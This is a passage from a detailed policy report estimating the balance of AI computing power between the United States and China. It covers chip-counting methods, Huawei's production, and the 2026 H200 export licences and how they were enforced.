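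Developers also need chips to discover efficient methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big AI companies spend heavily on experiments to find the best training recipes before they commit to a large run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 probably took more compute overall once experiments are included. OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion, and Epoch AI expected final runs to grow again.

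A developer can avoid some of that expense through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes far less compute than discovering the same abilities independently. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, notes that part of the apparent efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models came from distillation or people labeling data. Limits on chips cannot prevent distillation, though AI companies can try to detect it on their own services.

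Copying mainly helps a follower stay close behind. Transformer reports that DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind the leaders. How much cheaper it is to follow than to lead is still unclear. Epoch AI compared research spending with the cost of final training runs at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found the evidence inconclusive.

A better argument against counting chips is that the largest developers may gain less from each additional chip. According to Transformer, Grok 4 had the largest known training run, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which had smaller runs. Good training data may also run short. Nesov expects the largest models of 2028 to have less than a quarter of the fresh data they could use, so developers would have to train on the same text repeatedly. If he is right, a tenfold advantage in chips will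 produce a smaller advantage in model quality than it does now.

A limit on how much extra chips can improve a model would matter less for inference. A developer that reaches the limit can still use extra chips to run more copies of its model. A hundred thousand chips will run about a hundred times as many copies as a thousand, however efficient the software becomes.

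## How is the balance of computing power between the United States and China estimated?

No public register lists the AI chips in either country, so analysts estimate each country's total from company accounts, customs records, reports of smuggling and satellite photographs, then divide the American total by the Chinese one. Their estimates of the US advantage range from about five times to more than thirty times. Much of that range exists because analysts count different things, and most of the rest because people outside China know little about the country's chips.

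### Counting the chips

The basic sum for China has five parts:

Compute = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips + rented chips − retired chips

Analysts estimate each country's total computing power by multiplying the number of chips of each kind by a weight and adding the results. The weight is usually the chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's, so the total is in "H100-equivalents". An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same arithmetic speed as an H100.

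ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, works through this sum. It starts with legal imports:

| Chip | Number bought | Weight | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 1 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | 35,500 | about 0.6 | 22,000 |
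| Total | 1,966,000 | | 463,000 |

H20s make up three-quarters of these chips but less than half of the compute. Measuring by compute is reasonable for training, but it undervalues the H20 for inference, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. If the chips were weighted by memory bandwidth instead, the H20s alone would be equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s.

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to computing power equal to 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Smuggled chips account for about 450,000 of the total, and Chinese-made and rented chips account for most of the rest.

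A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, calculates China's total from the work its chips do. It estimates that running all of China's AI services takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working nonstop. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000, and training adds 128,000. The article then assumes that these chips are only 20% of the country's total, because many others are in reserve, in transit or not yet running. That again gives 2.8 million, but the match is weak confirmation because the 20% comes largely from conversations with people in the field. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

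Rented chips are the hardest to count because cloud companies do not publish how many they rent to Chinese customers. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. More recent estimates are close to each other. In October, IFP estimated that China rented about 1 million of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents it could use, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives about 1.2 million for November, a fifth of China's compute. The rented share rises to a third if only clusters of more than 2,000 chips are counted, the size a developer needs for frontier training.

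Rented chips are also hard to assign to a country. If an American company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to ByteDance, the chip could count toward the United States, Malaysia or China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner, while the group's newer database of imports counts them by the country where they end up. Neither source measures who uses the chips. An analyst who adds rented chips to China's total should subtract them from the total of the owner's country to avoid counting them twice.

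Retired chips have little effect on the estimates so far. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the oldest chips are a tiny part of the total. Even if China had scrapped every A100 and A800 in ChinaTalk's count, its stock would be less than 4% smaller.

### Measuring a data center from above

Analysts can also add up the computing power of the data centers they can find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on November 6, 2026, covers a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI studied with satellite photographs. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains the method. Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that how much electricity it can use. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside,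 allowing for the delay between sale and installation. It checked the result against the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators.

The resulting estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The site had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and Epoch AI expects 104,000 by the end of December 2026. The estimated number of chips depends partly on a report that about 76% of server racks across the whole district are in use.

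Horinger's chips can draw 170 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute, so it gets about 40% as much computing from each megawatt.

Adding up known sites gives only a minimum for China. Horinger is one of the country's largest but holds less than 2% of IFP's 4.6 million. A Federal Reserve note (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. IFP wrote in October 2025 that the United States had a fivefold advantage in AI supercomputing capacity. If that number came from known sites, undiscovered Chinese ones would make the true ratio smaller, though American companies also keep some clusters secret. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that a system's location does not show who uses it, since the capacity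 of many systems is rented out over the cloud.

### The installed stock and one year's new chips

Estimates of the balance can compare each country's installed stock, which is every AI chip it still has, or only the chips it added in a given year. The American lead is much larger in new chips, though people often quote the two ratios interchangeably. China's stock includes chips it bought before the controls tightened and processors that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei, and it cannot easily get more of either.

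The latest figures, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, show that 72% of all AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. In April 2026, Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated the ratio at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. They weight each chip by its effectiveness, which may explain part of the difference, because Huawei's chips tend to perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest.

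For new chips, CFR compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's. Its median case has Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027. Its aggressive case doubles those numbers. Nvidia makes 4.5 million chips in 2025 and raises its output by half each year. Because Nvidia's chips also improve much faster, Huawei's computing power falls as a share of Nvidia's even in the aggressive case, from about 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. CFR adds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production would leave it below half of Nvidia's. The comparison isn't a national ratio, because it leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips in the United States, as well as the chips China imports, smuggles, rents or gets from Huawei's domestic rivals.

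| Estimate | What it compares | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, October 2025 | AI supercomputing capacity | about 5 times |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | All chips since 2022, by location | about 7 times |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan, April 2026 | Installed stock, weighted by effectiveness | 9–12 times |
| IFP, October 2026, in ServerNews | Capacity for training | about 16 times |
| CFR, December 2025 | Nvidia's and Huawei's new chips in 2026 | 25–50 times |
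| IFP, October 2025 | New chips in 2026, no exports or smuggling | 31 times |

People sometimes repeat these numbers without saying what they measure. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, without limiting this to training. The ratio is probably right only for training, if at all. Sixteen times IFP's figure of 4.6 million for China would be about 74 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's count for the whole world was 20 million in April, and the total is unlikely to have grown that much in six months.

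### Huawei's output and the chips TSMC made

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. CFR reports that the Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite a SemiAnalysis figure of about 800,000. If all of them were 910Cs, each with about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, Huawei's production would equal roughly 150,000 to 600,000 H100s. That would be between 1% and 4% of the 13.9 million H100-equivalents that IFP estimates for all American chip designers that year.

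Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a chip. Huawei's 910C chip needs two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, plus high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CFR cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 chips, but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 because it lacked enough HBM. Yield, the share of dies that work, is also uncertain. IFP found estimates between 5% and 20% for Huawei's chips, a range that could by itself change output fourfold.

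TSMC, rather than a Chinese factory, made about 2.9 million of the dies for Huawei through a front company before the end of 2024. Lennart Heim calculated in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that they had the computing power of about a million H100s. If Huawei has turned all of them into working chips, that million makes up more than a third of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. Analysts can easily count these dies twice, once as imports when TSMC delivered them and again as Huawei's production when it finished the chips.

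Stockpiled foreign parts also make China's own chipmaking capacity look larger than it is. As of October 2025, every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained a TSMC die and Korean memory, so IFP thought China might not yet have made these chips domestically in volume. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* found that much of Huawei's production still depended on the stockpiled dies.

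Memory now limits Huawei's chip production more than the supply of dies does. IFP expected Chinese factories to make 2.2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, enough for 275,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply that Huawei would produce less than half a percent as much computing power as Nvidia, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is "less than 4%". The difference suggests that most of Huawei's current production uses foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled.

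Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow to nine times, so without foreign memory Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, it would reach about 11%.

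### How the number format changes the ratio

One B300 counts as 2.5 H100s by 8-bit speed, 3.8 by total processing performance (TPP) and 7.6 by speed in the fastest number format each chip supports. The ratio depends on the format because the B300 can multiply 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot do.

This is why IFP has published three ratios for the same chips. It forecasts that American designers will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, measured by TPP, and that US buyers will get three-quarters of them, or 5.17 million. It expects Chinese companies to make the equivalent of 167,000 B300s, which gives a US-to-China ratio of 31 to 1. In 8-bit arithmetic, the B300 loses the advantage it has at lower precision, so China's chips are equivalent to about 250,000 B300s and the ratio is 21 to 1.

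For the third ratio, IFP supposes that US companies use 4-bit arithmetic wherever they can and that China's own chips do not support it. About 70% of their new compute supports it, and IFP counts that part three times:

0.3 + (0.7 × 3) = 2.4

Measuring chips by their 4-bit performance makes the US total 2.4 times as large and raises the ratio of US to Chinese computing power from 21 to 49, even though neither country's number of chips changes. Companies now commonly run models in 4 bits but rarely disclose what precision they use to train them, so the best figure probably lies between 21 and 49.

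Arithmetic speed at any precision also doesn't capture some of the improvement in new chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. The United States buys most of the newest chips, so its lead in running agents may be larger than its lead in arithmetic, although China's many H20s have the opposite effect.

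### What exports would do to the ratio

In October 2025, when the Trump administration was considering sales of the B30A to China, IFP estimated how those sales would change the balance of computing power. Its scenarios count only new chips in 2026 and measure them by TPP. The results depend on how many chips China buys and on whether manufacturers can make more to meet the extra demand. If they can't, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers.

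| What China gets in 2026, besides its own chips | China's new compute, in B300s | US advantage if supply grows | US advantage if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 167,000 | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips, 4% of US production | 443,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned production | 1.3 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned production | 2.1 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all US companies' planned production | 3.3 million | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

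Smuggling alone cuts the lead by almost two-thirds, because China's own production is so small. The 26% is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls, which is a reasonable guide to demand. The last row is much less plausible, because companies such as Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their chips, would have to start selling nearly half of them to China.

IFP made a similar estimate for the H200 in December 2025. It assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much as in the B30A scenarios but get 70% as much computing power per dollar. It also assumed up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some continued smuggling of Blackwells. With no limit on the number of H200s, the US advantage in new chips would fall to between 1.3 and 4.0 times in 8-bit arithmetic, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American companies made full use of 4-bit arithmetic. IFP's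 summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2 instead of 1.3, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the assumptions.

The scenarios probably exaggerate what China would gain, because they leave out the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. A Chinese company that buys 10,000 H200s and stops renting 10,000 abroad has no more compute than before, but in IFP's count China gains 10,000 chips. However, owning the chips protects the company from a later ban on renting.

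### Adding a million H200s

Suppose China buys a million H200s on top of the chips it would otherwise have. Its starting stock is taken from ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The U.S. stock is estimated at 14.4 million, which is 72% of Epoch AI's world total of 20 million. The table also shows the low and high ends of ChinaTalk's range.

| China's stock before the sale | Increase | US advantage before | US advantage after |
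|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 56% | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| 2.8 million | 36% | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 4.8 million | 21% | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Uncertainty about how much computing power China already has affects the estimated balance more than the H200 sale does. Before any H200s arrive, the ratio of U.S. to Chinese computing power could be anywhere from 3 to 8. A rule that tied exports to a fixed ratio, as some members of Congress want, could allow or forbid the same shipment depending on whose estimate officials used.

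The sale looks far bigger when compared with one year's new chips. By IFP's 8-bit figures, China would make about 630,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and US buyers would get about 13 million. Selling China a million H200s would cut the ratio of new US to Chinese computing power from 21 to 8. CFR estimated a larger effect in January 2026, calculating that a million H200s would increase the AI compute China installed that year by 250%, which implies that China would otherwise install only about 400,000 H100-equivalents. The 36% and the 250% describe the same sale, so advocates on each side can choose the figure they prefer. The total stock is the better guide for a frontier training run, which depends on all the chips a developer can gather, but new chips show more about where the balance is heading.

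### How the forecasts for 2026 have held up

The forecasts for Huawei look about right so far, though the year has not ended. Epoch AI estimates, in a September 2026 update, that Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. That fits both of CFR's cases. It also roughly fits IFP's forecast of 1–2% of total US production, since Nvidia accounts for about 63% of that total.

IFP seems to have underestimated production of Google's chips. It put them at about 13% of US production, which would be 3.4 million H100-equivalents for the whole of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps design the chips and supplies them to Google, shipped 1 million in the second quarter and 2 million in the third, together nearly as many as IFP's figure for the year.

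IFP's smuggling scenario was the most accurate for China. Washington never approved the B30A, so the scenarios with large B30A exports did not happen. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. IFP's figure for October 2026 is 3.6 million, excluding the rented chips. China therefore seems to have added about 1.6 million in ten months, close to the 1.7 million in the smuggling scenario for the whole year. This comparison is rough because the 2025 figure comes from Epoch AI and the 2026 figure from IFP.

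IFP now expects the compute available to China to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, including 2.8 million in rented chips. That forecast predates the November 2026 rule on remote access, so the rented amount may be much smaller. About 65% of the total would be American-designed chips, so US government decisions will affect China's total more than Huawei's likely production by then.

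## What happened when the United States allowed H200 sales to China?

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved the export to China of about 880,000 AI chips, all either Nvidia H200s or AMD's similar MI325X. Probably only about a tenth of these had reached Chinese companies by November 17, 2026, when Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The Chinese government held back most of the rest, so the American limits on how many chips can be sold and who can use them have barely been tested in practice.

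### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration had already tried charging for export licenses with the weaker H20. It required a license for that chip in April 2025, then reversed course in August and granted licenses in return for 15% of the revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Stock Is ‘Clear Buying Opportunity’* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors later that month that some Chinese customers had received licenses, but that the company had not resumed sales. Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast for the next quarter, although Kress said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical issues subside".

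On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. This was a much larger concession than the previous one, since the H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, the decision followed a summit with President Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

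### The conditions of the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the announcement into effect in January. Besides keeping the chip below the ceilings on TPP and memory bandwidth, a seller that wants case-by-case review has to meet four main conditions:

- Number: the 50% cap on exports of each product to China and Macau is measured in total TPP, from the product's launch to the date of the application.
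- Supply: the exports must not delay any American order for any of the seller's advanced chips. They must also not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Users: no military, weapons or blacklisted user may receive the chips or use them remotely, and the seller must describe how the buyer screens its customers and guards the site.
- Testing: the American laboratory that checks each shipment must have no financial interest in the sale.

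Each product's export cap depends only on U.S. sales of that product, so selling more Blackwells in the United States does not allow Nvidia to export more H200s.

CNAS doubts that any seller could honestly certify the supply condition. The H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and packaging as the better Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had said its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix had already sold all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it could make in 2026, and Micron could supply only half to two-thirds of what its main customers wanted. The condition also protects only American buyers, so exports to China could still lengthen the wait for companies in allied countries.

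A Chinese buyer that rents out computing power, as Alibaba and Tencent do, also needs BIS's permission to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed on the license. Read literally, this would stop such a company from releasing an open-weight model trained on H200s unless BIS agreed, because anyone, including the Chinese army, could download it. BIS would probably struggle to find out which chips a company had used to train a particular model. The rule specifies only that BIS will check sellers' certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate".

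The 25% charge is separate from the rule. It is an import tariff that Trump imposed on the H200 and the MI325X by proclamation on January 14. Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported from the United States, and chips sent to China directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the H200s into the United States first, where the laboratory tests them and the government collects the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and CNAS suggests that the testing requirement may partly be a way around that ban. The tariff makes each chip more expensive but does not limit how many China can buy.

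### How many chips the cap allows

BIS did not publish the number of chips that the 50% cap would allow, so CNAS estimated it from Epoch AI's sales data. The table converts AMD's chips to H200-equivalents based on their 8-bit speed.

| Step | H200 | MI325X |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | 2,000,000 | 97,000 |
| Sold for use in the United States (85%) | 1,700,000 | 82,000 |
| Allowed to China (50% of US sales) | 850,000 | 41,000 |

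The total is about 890,000, but both main inputs are rough. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips of all kinds, and CNAS inferred from the H200's release date that about two million of them were H200s. The 85% is the American share of the world's AI computing power outside China in early 2025, which may differ from the American share of H200 sales. If Nvidia had sold 2.5 million H200s, the cap would allow China about 1.1 million chips.

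Because each product has its own cap, China could buy more chips in total if BIS licensed more products. The H100 also falls below the performance ceilings. By the same arithmetic, the 2.3 million Hopper chips that were not H200s would add about 980,000 chips. Including these and AMD's other eligible chips, CNAS calculated a total of 2.3 million H200-equivalents. CNAS thought this total unlikely because the H200 and the MI325X were the only eligible chips on which the government would collect its 25%.

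The cap is a percentage, but the number of chips China may buy hardly grows because American companies moved to Blackwell chips in early 2025 and have bought few H200s since. CNAS accepts that the US lead will widen even if China buys its full allowance, provided American computing power keeps tripling every year. It still objects to the size of the allowance, which is more than twice the 390,000 H200-equivalents CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. The administration can also change the rule or approve exports above the cap at any time.

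### What the licensing records show

Export licenses are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the H200 and MI325X applications. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that 3.4 million chips were requested and more than 879,000 were approved. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), from a local American site that automates some of its reporting, cites a BIS summary dated May 11 that lists 879,868 chips approved out of 3,444,160 requested.

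Of the 54 applications BIS had received, it had approved 21, rejected one, returned nine without a decision and was still reviewing 23, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). The table shows the approved buyers that iXBT names and, for some of them, the date the Pentagon added them to its list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military. Those dates come from Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

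| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 | No |
| Tencent | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then since June 2026 |
| Li Auto | 8,260 | No |
| Great Wall Motor | 4,800 | No |
| BYD | 4,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then since June 2026 |

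These seven companies account for about half of the approved chips. Mast's committee stressed that BIS had approved sales to companies the Pentagon links to the military. Tencent was on the Pentagon's list of such companies when BIS approved its license, but Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not, because the Pentagon had withdrawn its February list soon after issuing it. Being on the list does not in itself prohibit exports to a company, but the Commerce Department and the Pentagon clearly viewed the same companies differently.

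Alibaba got only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips requested for it, while Eastland and Ford report that BIS approved the full requests for Tencent, Baidu and BYD. Tencent's case is unclear because J News Network describes a December 19, 2025 application to send it 445,000 H200s. Both accounts could be right if Nvidia later replaced that application with a smaller one.

Nvidia had also asked to send more than 1.1 million chips to ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud operations in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all five applications without a decision. The applications were unlikely to succeed because the January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. If the 3.4 million total includes those chips, as it appears to, BIS approved about 38% of the chips requested for China itself, rather than a quarter.

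The approved total is very close to CNAS's estimate of the cap. Officials may have stopped approving licenses when they reached the cap, but CNAS's estimate is rough, so the match could be a coincidence. BIS has since approved more buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, so the total may now be above 890,000.

The individual approvals were also larger than many people had thought. Earlier news reports put the limit at 75,000 chips per buyer, enough to match the largest training run of 2026 in about eight months. With 150,000 H200s, ByteDance or Tencent could match that run in about four months.

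### How many chips arrived

Few of the approved chips had shipped by mid-July. In May, BIS's records listed the approved licenses as "Approved, not shipped". On July 14, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

The first sizable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A source quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* said that by November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

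Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of the total. The company earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, about 2.2% of its data-center revenue, up from less than 1% the quarter before. A server with eight H200s normally costs about $300,000, or $37,500 per chip, so $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips. The true number is probably higher, because the server price includes other parts and the server maker's profit, so Nvidia receives less than $37,500 per chip. A reasonable guess for all deliveries is 60,000 to 100,000 chips, or 7–11% of the number approved.

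The sales therefore added little to China's computing power. The chips that probably arrived increased the country's stock, as estimated by ChinaTalk, by 2–4%, while the full 880,000 would have increased it by almost a third.

Most of the rest seem to be in Hong Kong. A Reuters report carried by CNA cites two people familiar with the matter who put the stockpile there at about 600,000 H200s. At normal prices those chips would be worth around $20 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales to China, so Nvidia has probably not yet sold most of them. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips are already past the point where American officials can stop a shipment. If Beijing changed its policy, they could reach mainland data centers quickly.

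The stockpile may also have reduced the supply of chips in the United States. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. The 600,000 chips now in Hong Kong contain 3.6 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), more than the 2.2 million that the Institute for Progress expected Chinese factories to make in all of 2026. Some of the chips may come from older stock. But if Nvidia made most of them in 2026, they used memory and TSMC capacity that could have gone into chips for American customers, which the supply condition was meant to prevent.

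Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier, after reports of a relationship with a Chinese executive whom US officials have linked to Chinese intelligence. That link has not been publicly proven, and Huang says he did not believe she was a spy. The board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Nvidia may have wanted to avoid further political trouble, but it also had little business to lose. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise, China had largely refused the chips even before the halt.

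### Beijing's own limits

China never published a ban on the H200. In January 2026, according to CNAS, customs authorities reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". There was also talk of exemptions for universities and research. CNAS compares this with 2021, when China restricted fertilizer exports through customs inspections rather than an explicit ban. Informal orders are easy to tighten or relax, which was useful to Beijing before a summit with Trump planned for April.

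In July, the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had begun offering Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Each purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. For inference, the government wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first. China might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, less than a quarter of the number the United States had approved by May.

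This division of work makes sense because Chinese chips are furthest behind in training. Beijing allowed imports where its own industry was weakest and reserved the growing inference market for companies such as Huawei.

Regulators also wanted each company to keep most of its American-licensed chips outside the mainland, and they directed buyers toward Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware notes that Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run these chips. Running at full power, the servers for 600,000 H200s would need about 765 megawatts, more than four times the power needed by the chips in Huawei's large data center in Horinger.

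Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A 25% tariff is unlikely to have deterred buyers at those prices. Nvidia also said in an August filing with US regulators that the Chinese government had restricted some H200 sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

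The same buyers turned to weaker chips in much larger numbers. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Nvidia can sell this card to China because its performance is low enough to comply with the export rules. The 50% cap applies only to chips licensed under the January rule, so it apparently does not limit these orders.

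### Can the United States enforce the conditions inside China?

CNAS calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", mainly because American officials have no good way to see who uses a chip once it is in China. The license applications provide some evidence for this. Several of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra, New Matrix or Aivres, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee describes as possible fronts for chip smuggling. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told the committee on December 2 that Chinese customers had asked Nvidia to use the first two as go-betweens for H200 sales. When members asked about the smuggling reports, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered, according to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

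He has a point about the balance of computing power between the two countries, since an H200 adds the same amount to China's total whichever Chinese company owns it. But the conditions on users are meant to keep the chips away from the military, and they can't do that if an approved buyer can pass its chips on.

A blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October, according to a Reuters report cited in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The purchase shows that a military-linked organization can get the chips despite the American blacklist. It does not prove that the license conditions failed, because the university may have bought the chips on the unofficial market rather than through a licensed buyer.

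Critics also object to how BIS settled the conditions. Teter said that Kessler sent him a draft in early 2026, and that he passed it to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. He then combined their edits and presented their position on a call with US agencies. It is unclear whether BIS accepted any of the changes. The Commerce Department replied that its agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with license applicants, and that the result was "a lengthy and robust set of licence conditions". Some consultation is sensible, since customers won't buy under terms they cannot meet. But it is a problem here because the rule relies on the same Chinese companies to screen out military users.

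Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, who doubts that the department did any serious security review before approving the licenses. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* reports the department's defense that the January rule "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. The records give each side some support. In the department's favor, BIS approved only a quarter of the chips requested. But it had rejected only one application outright by May, and approving fewer chips does not show that it checked who would use them.

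Many in Congress did not want to leave the matter to BIS. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to advance a bill that would let Congress block such exports, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

According to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, Nvidia says its approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Huang also argues more broadly that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, an argument that does not depend on whether the conditions work. Before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with restricted Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had never knowingly sold to customers it expected to divert them. According to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by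 Congress over AI chip smuggling*, he proposed remedies including a new chief compliance officer and Fleet Intelligence, a technology Nvidia designed to help detect diverted chips.

CNAS had suggested in January that BIS require chips to report their location. Location reports could reveal that a server had moved from Tencent's data center to a military site, but not that a military unit was renting the same server remotely.

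## How are chips limited outside China, including those Chinese companies rent?

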